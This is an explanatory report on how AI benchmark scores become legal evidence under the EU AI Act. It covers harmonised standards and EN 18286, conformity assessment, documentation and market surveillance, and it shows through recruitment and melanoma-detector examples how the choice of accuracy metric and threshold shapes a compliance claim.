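# How AI Benchmarks Become Legal Evidence of Conformity under the EU AI Act

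## How EU product law turns a test result into legal evidence

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for AI on the EU market. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices outright and puts most of its detailed duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system or model and places it on the EU market. An AI system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, as recruitment, credit scoring and border control are. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems must achieve, among other things, "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act sets no figure for that level and no test for measuring it. Standards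 bodies, regulators and the providers themselves have to supply both, and the legal weight of a test depends on which of them chose it and under what procedure.

A hypothetical company sells software for sorting job applications. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the software is a high-risk AI system. The company tested it on a public collection of 5,000 old applications that recruiters had marked as suitable or unsuitable, and its output matched the recruiters' judgement on 94% of them. The sales department wants to tell customers that the software therefore complies with the AI Act. What legal weight does the 94% result have?

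The collection of applications, together with its scoring rule, is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models or systems. The metric is the formula that turns the results into a number, here the share of correct answers. The acceptance threshold is the score at which a result counts as good enough, which the company has set at 90%. All of these choices matter. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 applicants were suitable, and the software selected 300 of them along with 100 unsuitable ones. It gave 4,700 correct answers, or 94%, but missed 40% of the suitable applicants. A program that rejected every applicant would find no suitable ones but still reach the 90% threshold, because it would be right about the 4,500 who were unsuitable.

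Nobody with legal authority chose the applications, the formula or the pass mark. Running the test had no legal consequence either, because the Act excludes scientific research and most testing before sale from its scope (Article 2, Emerging Technology Observatory copy). The score begins to matter legally when the company puts the software on the market and must show that it meets the requirements.

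### Essential requirements, standards and checks

The Act regulates software using a method the EU developed for physical products. Since 1985, under the "New Approach" policy, EU legislators have confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to the European Ombudsman. An essential requirement is a result that the law demands without specifying the technical means of achieving it. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

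Conformity assessment checks a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Once the system is on the market, national authorities carry out market surveillance, in which they can ask for documents, examine the system and order changes.

For a lift, a standard can specify a test load, and an inspector can watch whether the brakes hold. The accuracy requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act has no such obvious test, because the right level of accuracy depends on what the software decides and about whom. The Act also protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and there is less engineering practice for measuring harm to rights. The Act therefore depends much more on standards than most product laws do.

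### Article 40: the presumption of conformity

Under Article 40, a harmonised standard gains legal force only once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. Authorities must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

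The European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards describe the long process that leads to citation. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards with experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance against the Act and cites it only if the review is favourable. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements, so a provider can look up which requirements the presumption of conformity covers.

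The presumption helps the provider by moving the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. How much it strengthens a test score as evidence depends on what the standard requires. If a cited standard required recruitment software to score at least 90% on a named test, the company's 94% would carry real weight, because an authority that doubted the software would have to show why a pass was not enough. If the standard instead required providers to pick a suitable metric, set a threshold and record their reasons, the company could earn the presumption with a pass mark of its own choosing. The presumption would then attach to the care it took over that choice, and the 94% would be one entry in the record.

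Providers do not have to use a harmonised standard and can demonstrate compliance by another technical solution, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page. A company that does so loses the presumption of conformity and must argue directly that it meets the requirements. That may be workable for a large firm with a legal department, but for a small one, following the standard is likely to be cheaper even where the firm's own method is better.

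A standard may also not cover everything the law requires. KAN's *Presumption of conformity* page, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warns that citation does not guarantee coverage of every necessary aspect and advises users to carry out their own risk assessment as well. The gaps are currently very wide under the AI Act. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has kept up to date. That standard, EN 18286, concerns quality management, so following it gives a provider no presumption about the accuracy of any system.

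An authority can also rebut the presumption. If it restricts a system on its national market, it must tell the other member states why, and Article 79(6) lists "shortcomings" in the harmonised standards as one possible reason. The legislators foresaw that a provider might fully follow a standard and still sell a system that breaks the law.

In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and tied it more closely to related laws. A system that satisfies the cybersecurity conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, now also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The amendment moved machinery largely out of the AI Act and into its own regulation. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, machine builders can claim a presumption of conformity with that law by following the standards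 cited under the AI Act. A test in an AI Act standard could therefore gain legal weight under machinery law, even though it was not written for that law.

### Article 41: rules the Commission can write itself

If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are technical rules of its own. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out the conditions. The Commission must have asked for a standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways:

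- no standards body accepted it;
- the standards missed their deadline;
- the standards deal insufficiently with fundamental rights;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must not already reference a standard covering the requirements in question, and the Commission must not expect such a reference within a reasonable period. The Commission then consults an advisory forum of outside stakeholders, informs the EU's committee on standards, and adopts the rules under a procedure in which member states vote.

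Common specifications carry the same presumption as a cited standard, with the same limit to what they cover. They are harder to depart from, because a provider who does so must "duly justify" that its own solution reaches at least an equivalent level. If the Commission wrote a 90% threshold on a named benchmark into a common specification, the recruitment company could still use a different test, but it would have to show that its test was at least as strict. Common specifications are also meant to be temporary, and the Commission must repeal them, or the overlapping parts, once it cites a standard on the same requirements. A member state that finds them inadequate can ask for an amendment.

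The legislators meant this power for rare use, and a recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40* page calls common specifications "an exceptional fall back solution". The missed deadlines for the high-risk standards already satisfy the condition about lateness. Because JTC 21 already has drafts, it is a matter of judgement whether the Commission can still expect a citation "within a reasonable period". MLex, in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, reported that Commission officials had told EU lawmakers they were not considering common specifications at that point. The word "mandatory" slightly overstates the obligation, since a provider may depart from common specifications if it gives reasons, but industry would still notice the difference from harmonised standards.

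### Article 43: who does the checking

Most providers assess their own Annex III systems. For points 2 to 8 of the annex, which include recruitment, the Act prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body (European Commission, *Article 43*). The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex VI*). Nobody outside the recruitment company therefore has to check its 94% result before the first customer installs the software. A harmonised standard on accuracy would strengthen the company's legal position but would still not require an outside inspector.

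Providers of the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, however, may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to carry out conformity assessments.

AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure set by the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Under the rule as the European Union rewrote it in 2026, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. There is not yet a full set of such standards, and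 a missing one can mean an outside assessment for these manufacturers, as it can for makers of biometric systems.

A substantial modification to a system requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, this does not apply to changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the original documentation. The recruitment company could retrain its software under a plan it had documented beforehand, but if it redesigned the software, it would have to repeat the assessment, including the test that produced the old score. The Commission may extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8 of Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

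### Annex IV: the test report in the file

Every provider of a high-risk system, including one that assesses its own compliance, must draw up technical documentation demonstrating that the system complies. An ordinary benchmark result enters the legal process through this documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. The file must describe the testing procedures, the test data and their main characteristics, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. It must include the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also give the system's expected overall accuracy for its intended purpose and its accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom customers will use it.

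Point 4 is short but may be the hardest item to write well. It requires "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system." The recruitment company would have to explain why the share of correct answers is a suitable measure for software that can score well while missing two in five suitable candidates. It would probably also need to report the share of suitable applicants found and explain why 5,000 old applications resemble the ones its customers receive. The company must also record in the file any decision to trade off one requirement against another.

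Point 7 links the file to Article 40 by having the provider list the cited standards it has applied in full or in part. A provider that has applied none describes in detail the solutions it adopted instead. Some of the information also goes to customers. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the instructions for use should declare the expected level of the performance metrics.

Smaller firms may use a simplified documentation form, and a maker of a regulated product draws up one set of documents for both the AI Act and the product law. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the Commission can amend Annex IV to keep pace with technical progress. However, the annex does not prescribe a common test or format for results, so the files for two recruitment systems may not be comparable. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which proposes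 a way to link legal requirements to concrete checks, describes verification evidence as "fragmented across actors, disciplines, and use cases".

### Market surveillance: the score under investigation

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service, describes how the Act divides work between checks before and after sale. National market surveillance authorities are responsible for most AI systems after sale. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is responsible for many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines.

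An investigation under Article 79 begins when an authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the authority must then evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements, including those unrelated to the original suspicion. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market. That measure stands if neither another member state's authority nor the Commission objects within three months.

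The source of a test report affects its weight. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on checking products after sale, requires authorities to take "due account" of reports and certificates from accredited conformity assessment bodies. The chapter containing this rule, *Organisation, Activities and Obligations of Market Surveillance Authorities*, also lets authorities in one member state use evidence from another. If the recruitment company's own staff run the benchmark, the authority will read the results and may believe them, but it need not give them any particular weight.

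### The separate track for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks. The Act regulates these models in a separate chapter, which the Commission alone enforces, through the AI Office. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", have extra duties under Articles 51 and 55, including model evaluation. Article 40 would give these providers the presumption of conformity too, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards on which to base it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. In the meantime, providers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. According to a recital of the 2026 amendments, codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A provider that runs every test in the code therefore has good evidence to offer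 the AI Office, but it still bears the burden of proof.

### Four legal uses of a test

Across both tracks, a test result can serve four legal functions, and much of the confusion about "compliance benchmarks" comes from mixing them up.

| Legal use | Example | What the result does |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a model | A capability score that helps the Commission decide whether a model has systemic risk | Brings extra duties or leaves the model without them |
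| Supporting a presumption | A test that a provider runs because a cited standard requires it | Helps to show conformity with the standard, after which authorities must disprove compliance |
| Documenting a provider's claim | A signed test report in the Annex IV file | Supports the provider's own case, with no presumption |
| Serving as evidence in enforcement | A test that an authority runs or examines during an investigation | Helps to justify an order to correct, withdraw or recall, or a decision to take no action |

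A high score helps a provider in most of these cases, but in classification it can be unwelcome because it may bring the model under the stricter rules. Classification also does not establish whether the provider fulfils the extra duties those rules impose.

For now, the recruitment company's 94% can only document the company's own claim and serve as evidence later. It cannot support a presumption of conformity, because no cited standard calls for the test. The evidence can also count against the company, because the authority is not bound by the metric the company chose for its brochure. The file that supports the 94% must contain the test logs, and an investigator can work out from them in a few minutes that the software missed 200 of the 500 suitable applicants.

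### The amended timetable

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Since standards are voluntary, the high-risk rules could in principle have applied without them. Each provider would then have had to work out its own proof of "appropriate" accuracy, and each national authority would have had to decide for itself whether the proof was good enough. Every provider of a biometric system would have needed a notified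 body. The legislators cited the prospect of higher costs as a reason for delay, along with the national authorities, which were also late. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act had entries for eight of the 27 member states.

The extra time may not solve the problem. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She has a point about the standards, at least. The amendments oblige the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together, but they do not make the existing drafts easier to finish. The new dates are also fixed, so if the accuracy standard is not ready by December 2027, providers will have to comply without it.

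The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the recruitment company starts selling to private employers in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling the software without a conformity assessment, whatever the benchmark score.

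## The first cited standard: quality management without a pass mark

EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard cited so far under the AI Act. It covers the quality management system, which is the set of written policies, procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. The standard does not set a score that an AI system must reach.

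### From request to citation

The Commission's request of May 2023, M/593, came more than a year before the Act became law. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with M/613, which follows the Act's final text. According to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, M/613 also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on their progress and on what they have done to help small firms and civil society take part.

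JTC 21 gave the quality management standard to its Working Group 2. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small companies, leads that group. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard then in progress for the AI Act and found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

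The Commission ruled an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's, even though adopting it would have been quicker than writing a new one. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in 2023, and it sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights. If recruitment software overlooks suitable applicants, the risk to manage under the European draft is the harm to those applicants, whether or not the software company loses business.

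The European draft also narrows "quality" to mean compliance with the law. ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, includes customer expectations in the term, but under the draft's definition customer satisfaction is not evidence of quality.

CEN and CENELEC are separately considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but they do not intend it for citation under the AI Act. A company could therefore hold a certificate for a European standard on AI management that gives it no presumption of conformity.

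By the autumn of 2025 the draft standards for the AI Act were badly late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency package that the two organisations' technical boards adopted at their meeting of 14 to 16 October. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. The boards also changed the approval process. Normally a finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national standards bodies vote on it and anyone can comment through them, and the revised text then goes to a second ballot, the Formal Vote. Under the package, if the enquiry vote was favourable, CEN and CENELEC would skip the Formal Vote and publish the draft, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version.

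Both changes are open to objection. Drawing the group from experts who are already active favours organisations that could afford to send people from the start, and the working groups comment on a finished text instead of helping to shape it. Skipping the vote is more serious because the document has legal effects. Some comments may identify real errors, and if the Commission cited the standard before the next version was ready, providers could gain the presumption of conformity by following clauses the committee already planned to correct.

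CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. They also said they had consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, although this does not mean those organisations agreed.

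The public enquiry on the quality management draft opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and closed at the end of January 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed both voting criteria, one based on the number of national members in favour and the other weighted by population. It also drew 1,288 comments. National bodies could evidently still stop a text they disliked, which supports what CEN and CENELEC had said about the enquiry. The draft could also no longer skip the Formal Vote, because the boards had offered that only after a positive result.

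The project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and JTC 21 set aside 2 to 6 March in London for the answers that participants disputed. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission cited it on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

The Commission had planned for its own staff to carry out the final review of AI Act standards, with help from its Joint Research Centre and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product and not the company's "competence or resources". The last criterion suits a standard for lifts but fits EN 18286 poorly, because that standard's enquiry draft has whole clauses on staff competence and resources. Any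 standard written for Article 17 of the Act would have the same difficulty, since the article regulates the company itself.

### What the presumption covers

Annex ZA of EN 18286 sets out the limits of the presumption. It lists part of Article 11, on technical documentation, and part of Article 17, but marks paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 17 as not covered. Paragraph 2 ties the effort a provider must make to the size of its organisation, while paragraphs 3 and 4 deal with providers that already have quality or governance duties under other product laws or financial regulation. These paragraphs determine how the duty applies to a particular company, which a provider still has to work out from the law. Within Article 17, the presumption therefore mainly covers paragraph 1, which lists what a quality management system must contain, such as test procedures, data management and monitoring after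 sale.

If the recruitment company from the earlier example follows EN 18286 in full, the presumption covers its quality management system, but not the accuracy of the software, the data used to develop it or how people supervise it.

Under the enquiry draft, a provider that relies on neither a cited standard nor a common specification for a requirement must justify its solution and supply objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. No other standard has been cited and there are no common specifications, so the company's files must contain this justification and evidence for almost everything that matters to a job applicant.

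EN 18286 gives a provider a clear way to show that it has the right procedures, which is especially useful for a small firm that has never written any. It doesn't help the company establish whether the software picks the right people. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the standard's publication, therefore considerably overstates its effect in saying, "This standard changes everything."

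### Planned, recorded and repeatable tests

The enquiry draft covers testing in clause 8.4 (the published version uses different clause numbers). The provider first translates the law into requirements for its own system, including for accuracy, which must be unambiguous and checkable. It then turns these requirements into specifications and tests whether the system meets them (verification). Before sale, it must also finish testing whether the specifications were adequate for the system's intended purpose (validation).

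A test plan for verification must suit the intended purpose and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must follow best practice and state the test conditions so that others can repeat the test. It must also include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The provider must keep written evidence of the results, its conclusions and any action it took.

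The provider makes all the choices about content, including the benchmark, the metric and the acceptance threshold. For further information on testing accuracy, the draft only refers to another standard, which is also unfinished.

The recruitment company would have to put its 90% threshold in the plan, with the conditions of the test. It could not quietly lower the threshold to 85% after a bad result, because the draft requires control over changes to documents. An inspector could therefore compare what the company set out to achieve with what it got. But the company could have set the threshold at 85% from the start. It could also have relied only on the share of correct answers, in which case the program that rejects every applicant would pass verification.

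Validation ought to catch such a program, since software that never finds a suitable applicant is useless for recruitment. But the company carries out its own validation and sets the limits for that too. The draft encourages it to listen to others, and an example about software for managing or recruiting workers calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about possible impacts. However, the clause the example belongs to says only that the provider "should consider" consultation. In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation, so a provider can skip the consultation and still conform.

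A provider that buys test data or evaluation services must also have procedures to ensure that they meet its requirements, and must set criteria for choosing suppliers. A provider that bought a ready-made benchmark would therefore need a better reason for using it than the fact that its competitors use it.

A management standard of this kind can show that a company tests carefully, but not that a given system performs well. Two companies selling recruitment software could both conform to EN 18286 even if one's software found nine in ten suitable applicants and the other's found six in ten. A test report produced under the standard is still better evidence than a figure from a brochure, because an authority can see how the company obtained the result and repeat the test.

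Because providers choose their own tests, they can drop an outdated benchmark without waiting for JTC 21 to revise the standard. The draft requires them to review their system requirements for "continued appropriateness" and, where necessary, to make someone responsible for following the state of the art. But it sets no criterion for when a test has become too easy, so a weak one can stay in the plan until the provider or an authority objects.

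### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the public can see little of how they work. Their rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part in the drafting. The ETUC newsletter, one of the main sources of public information about JTC 21, had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described their transparency practices for the Ombudsman's inquiry.

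Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, had been asking about this since December 2024. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency "a key principle" for standards organisations and cited the code of conduct that participants hear about at the start of every meeting. The same code bars them from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes, which are not public.

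In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was then drafting the quality management standard. In July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not hold the documents. They are on an online platform. CEN and CENELEC control its JTC 21 folders, although several Commission officials have a login. The only affiliation the platform shows for each expert is the national standards body that appointed them. The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider but did not.

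The complaint described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It called for the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups. Experts' affiliations and meeting minutes would become public, consultants would have to name their clients, and the Commission would do more to balance the interests represented.

The best evidence on whether JTC 21's membership is balanced is a survey the committee ran in spring 2025. It received 146 replies from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC cautions that the replies may not be representative. The European Commission drew on the survey to tell the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figures support a weaker claim, because the Commission may have counted only people who replied.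 In that case, more than half means at least 74 of the 146, and if all 49 people who did not reply work for industry, those 74 would be only 38% of eligible participants. "Independents" may also include consultants, whose clients the complaint wanted disclosed. None of this proves that large companies dominate JTC 21, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on the matter.

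Some civil society groups do have influence. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for standardisation in all fields, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that the long procedures and the cost of taking part are still a serious obstacle for these organisations.

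The Commission rejected the comparison with expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that sell AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good argument against excluding industry, but it does not explain why participants' affiliations should be kept from the public, since publishing them would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would first have to assess how publication would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

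The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026. The official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The decision came six weeks after EN 18286 was cited, too late to affect how that standard was written. It concerns only the Commission's conduct because the Ombudsman has no power over private bodies.

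### Who can read them

CEN and CENELEC own the copyright in their standards and sell them through their national members. This drew little attention while standards were treated as voluntary technical documents, but two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to defend.

In the first case, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), a builder blamed cracks in a Dublin building on the crushed rock beneath it and sued the supplier. The contract required the rock to meet an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard. In October 2016 the Court said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over how such standards are developed, including its "detailed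 monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

The Court also held that, in a dispute over a private contract, the Irish court did not have to follow the harmonised standard's method for establishing whether the rock conformed. A test in a standard may therefore carry less weight when a customer sues the seller than it does with a market surveillance authority.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had tightened its supervision after this judgment. It now publishes references in the legislation series of the Official Journal instead of among the notices. It also listed its handbook on standardisation among the improvements, although the version it cited dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

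In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission. It held that the standards were part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

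For EN 18286, the decisive date is its citation on 14 October 2026. In the Commission's view, a standard has no legal effects before citation, so the judgment does not apply. The Commission accepts that it must disclose the text after citation. The judgment did not abolish copyright or require anyone to put standards online, so CEN and CENELEC can keep selling them, and anyone who does not want to pay has to ask the Commission. That can take time. The European Commission's *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025) deals with a lawyer's request for a list of standards. The lawyer first applied in May 2024, less than three months after the judgment, had to apply again in November, and received the second answer in 2025.

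Access to the documents that show how a standard was drafted is more disputed. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas are not law, so there "cannot be an overriding public interest" in releasing them. It also argues that it must refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This position goes further than the judgment. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. Whether the public has a right to see them will remain unsettled until someone takes the question to court.

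The Greek standards body put the enquiry draft of EN 18286 online, where anyone could read it. Only the final version has legal force, however, and CEN and CENELEC's policy is to sell it.

In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026), who writes for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Adach lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, and the question of access to them, among the problems that had built up under that law. The proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

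## The accuracy requirement and its unfinished standard

The enquiry draft of EN 18286 refers providers to a second standard for the details of accuracy testing. CEN and CENELEC are still writing that standard, which will support Article 15 of the Act, the source of the phrase "an appropriate level of accuracy".

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", so a good test result before sale is not enough. If applicants start writing their CVs differently and recruitment software then assesses them less accurately, the provider can fail to meet the requirement even though its original test was sound.

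Under paragraph 3, the provider must state the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The instructions go to the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system, such as an employer that buys the recruitment software. Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly when something goes wrong inside it or around it. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity.

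Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. This duty is light, because the paragraph sets no deadline and does not specify which uses need a benchmark. In April 2026, twenty months after the Act entered into force, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by lawyers and computer scientists, reported that it was still uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks or what form they would take.

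Even a finished benchmark would not create a presumption of conformity on its own. An authority might find a test backed by the Commission more persuasive than the provider's own, but the provider would still have to prove that its system complies.

### Accuracy as the ability to do the job

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the full text of request M/613, defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". This is broader than the usual meaning in machine learning, the share of answers that are correct, which the decision calls "statistical accuracy" and treats as one of several possible metrics.

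The request's wider meaning avoids the absurd result of treating the program that rejects every job applicant as accurate. That program has a statistical accuracy of 90%, but it cannot find suitable people. The drawback is that a provider can no longer determine whether it complies from a single number.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a recital of the Act also ties the level to the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under the request, this means accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research. A small company therefore does not have to match the best result in last month's research papers, but it would struggle to defend a method that practitioners have abandoned.

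### Which melanoma detector is better?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that nobody can measure accuracy without making value judgements. They identify four choices that decide whether a system looks accurate enough:

- which metrics to use;
- how to balance them against each other;
- what data to measure them on;
- where to set the acceptance threshold.

Their running example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It would probably be a high-risk system, because EU law treats such software as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

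Suppose 100,000 people use a melanoma app and 200 of them have the disease. A program that always answers "no" is right about the other 99,800, so its statistical accuracy is 99.8%. Detector A has a sensitivity of 90%, so it finds 90% of the melanomas, and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly clears 95% of the people without melanoma. Detector B flags fewer people, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

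| | Always "no" | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 180 | 160 |
| Melanomas missed | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 | 998 |
| Statistical accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | no alarms | 3.5% | 13.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Statistical accuracy ranks the useless program first because it counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as one error each. Detector A finds 180 melanomas and raises 4,990 false alarms, about 28 for each melanoma. Anyone who prefers it to the program that always answers "no" must therefore think that missing a melanoma is at least 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably agree without much thought.

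The choice between the two detectors is harder. Detector A finds 20 more melanomas than Detector B but also raises 3,992 more false alarms, about 200 for each extra melanoma. A developer could choose between them by fixing the relative weight of the two errors in advance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, an assumption that some ethicists reject.

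#### Balancing the metrics

Developers often combine several metrics into one, and the choice of combination can determine which detector scores higher. Detector A scores higher on balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which stays low if either of them is low. Detector B has the higher F1 score because so few of Detector A's alarms are correct.

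A more general version, the F-score, has a setting called beta that controls how much sensitivity counts relative to precision. Detector B still scores higher at the common setting of 2, and Detector A overtakes it only when beta exceeds about 12. An inspector who found "F-score, beta = 2" in a test report would have to do some arithmetic to work out how much weight the company had given to missed cancers.

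Another popular metric, AUROC, is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. It does not depend on the score needed to trigger an alarm. The two detectors could be the same program with the alarm set at different scores, in which case their AUROC would be identical.

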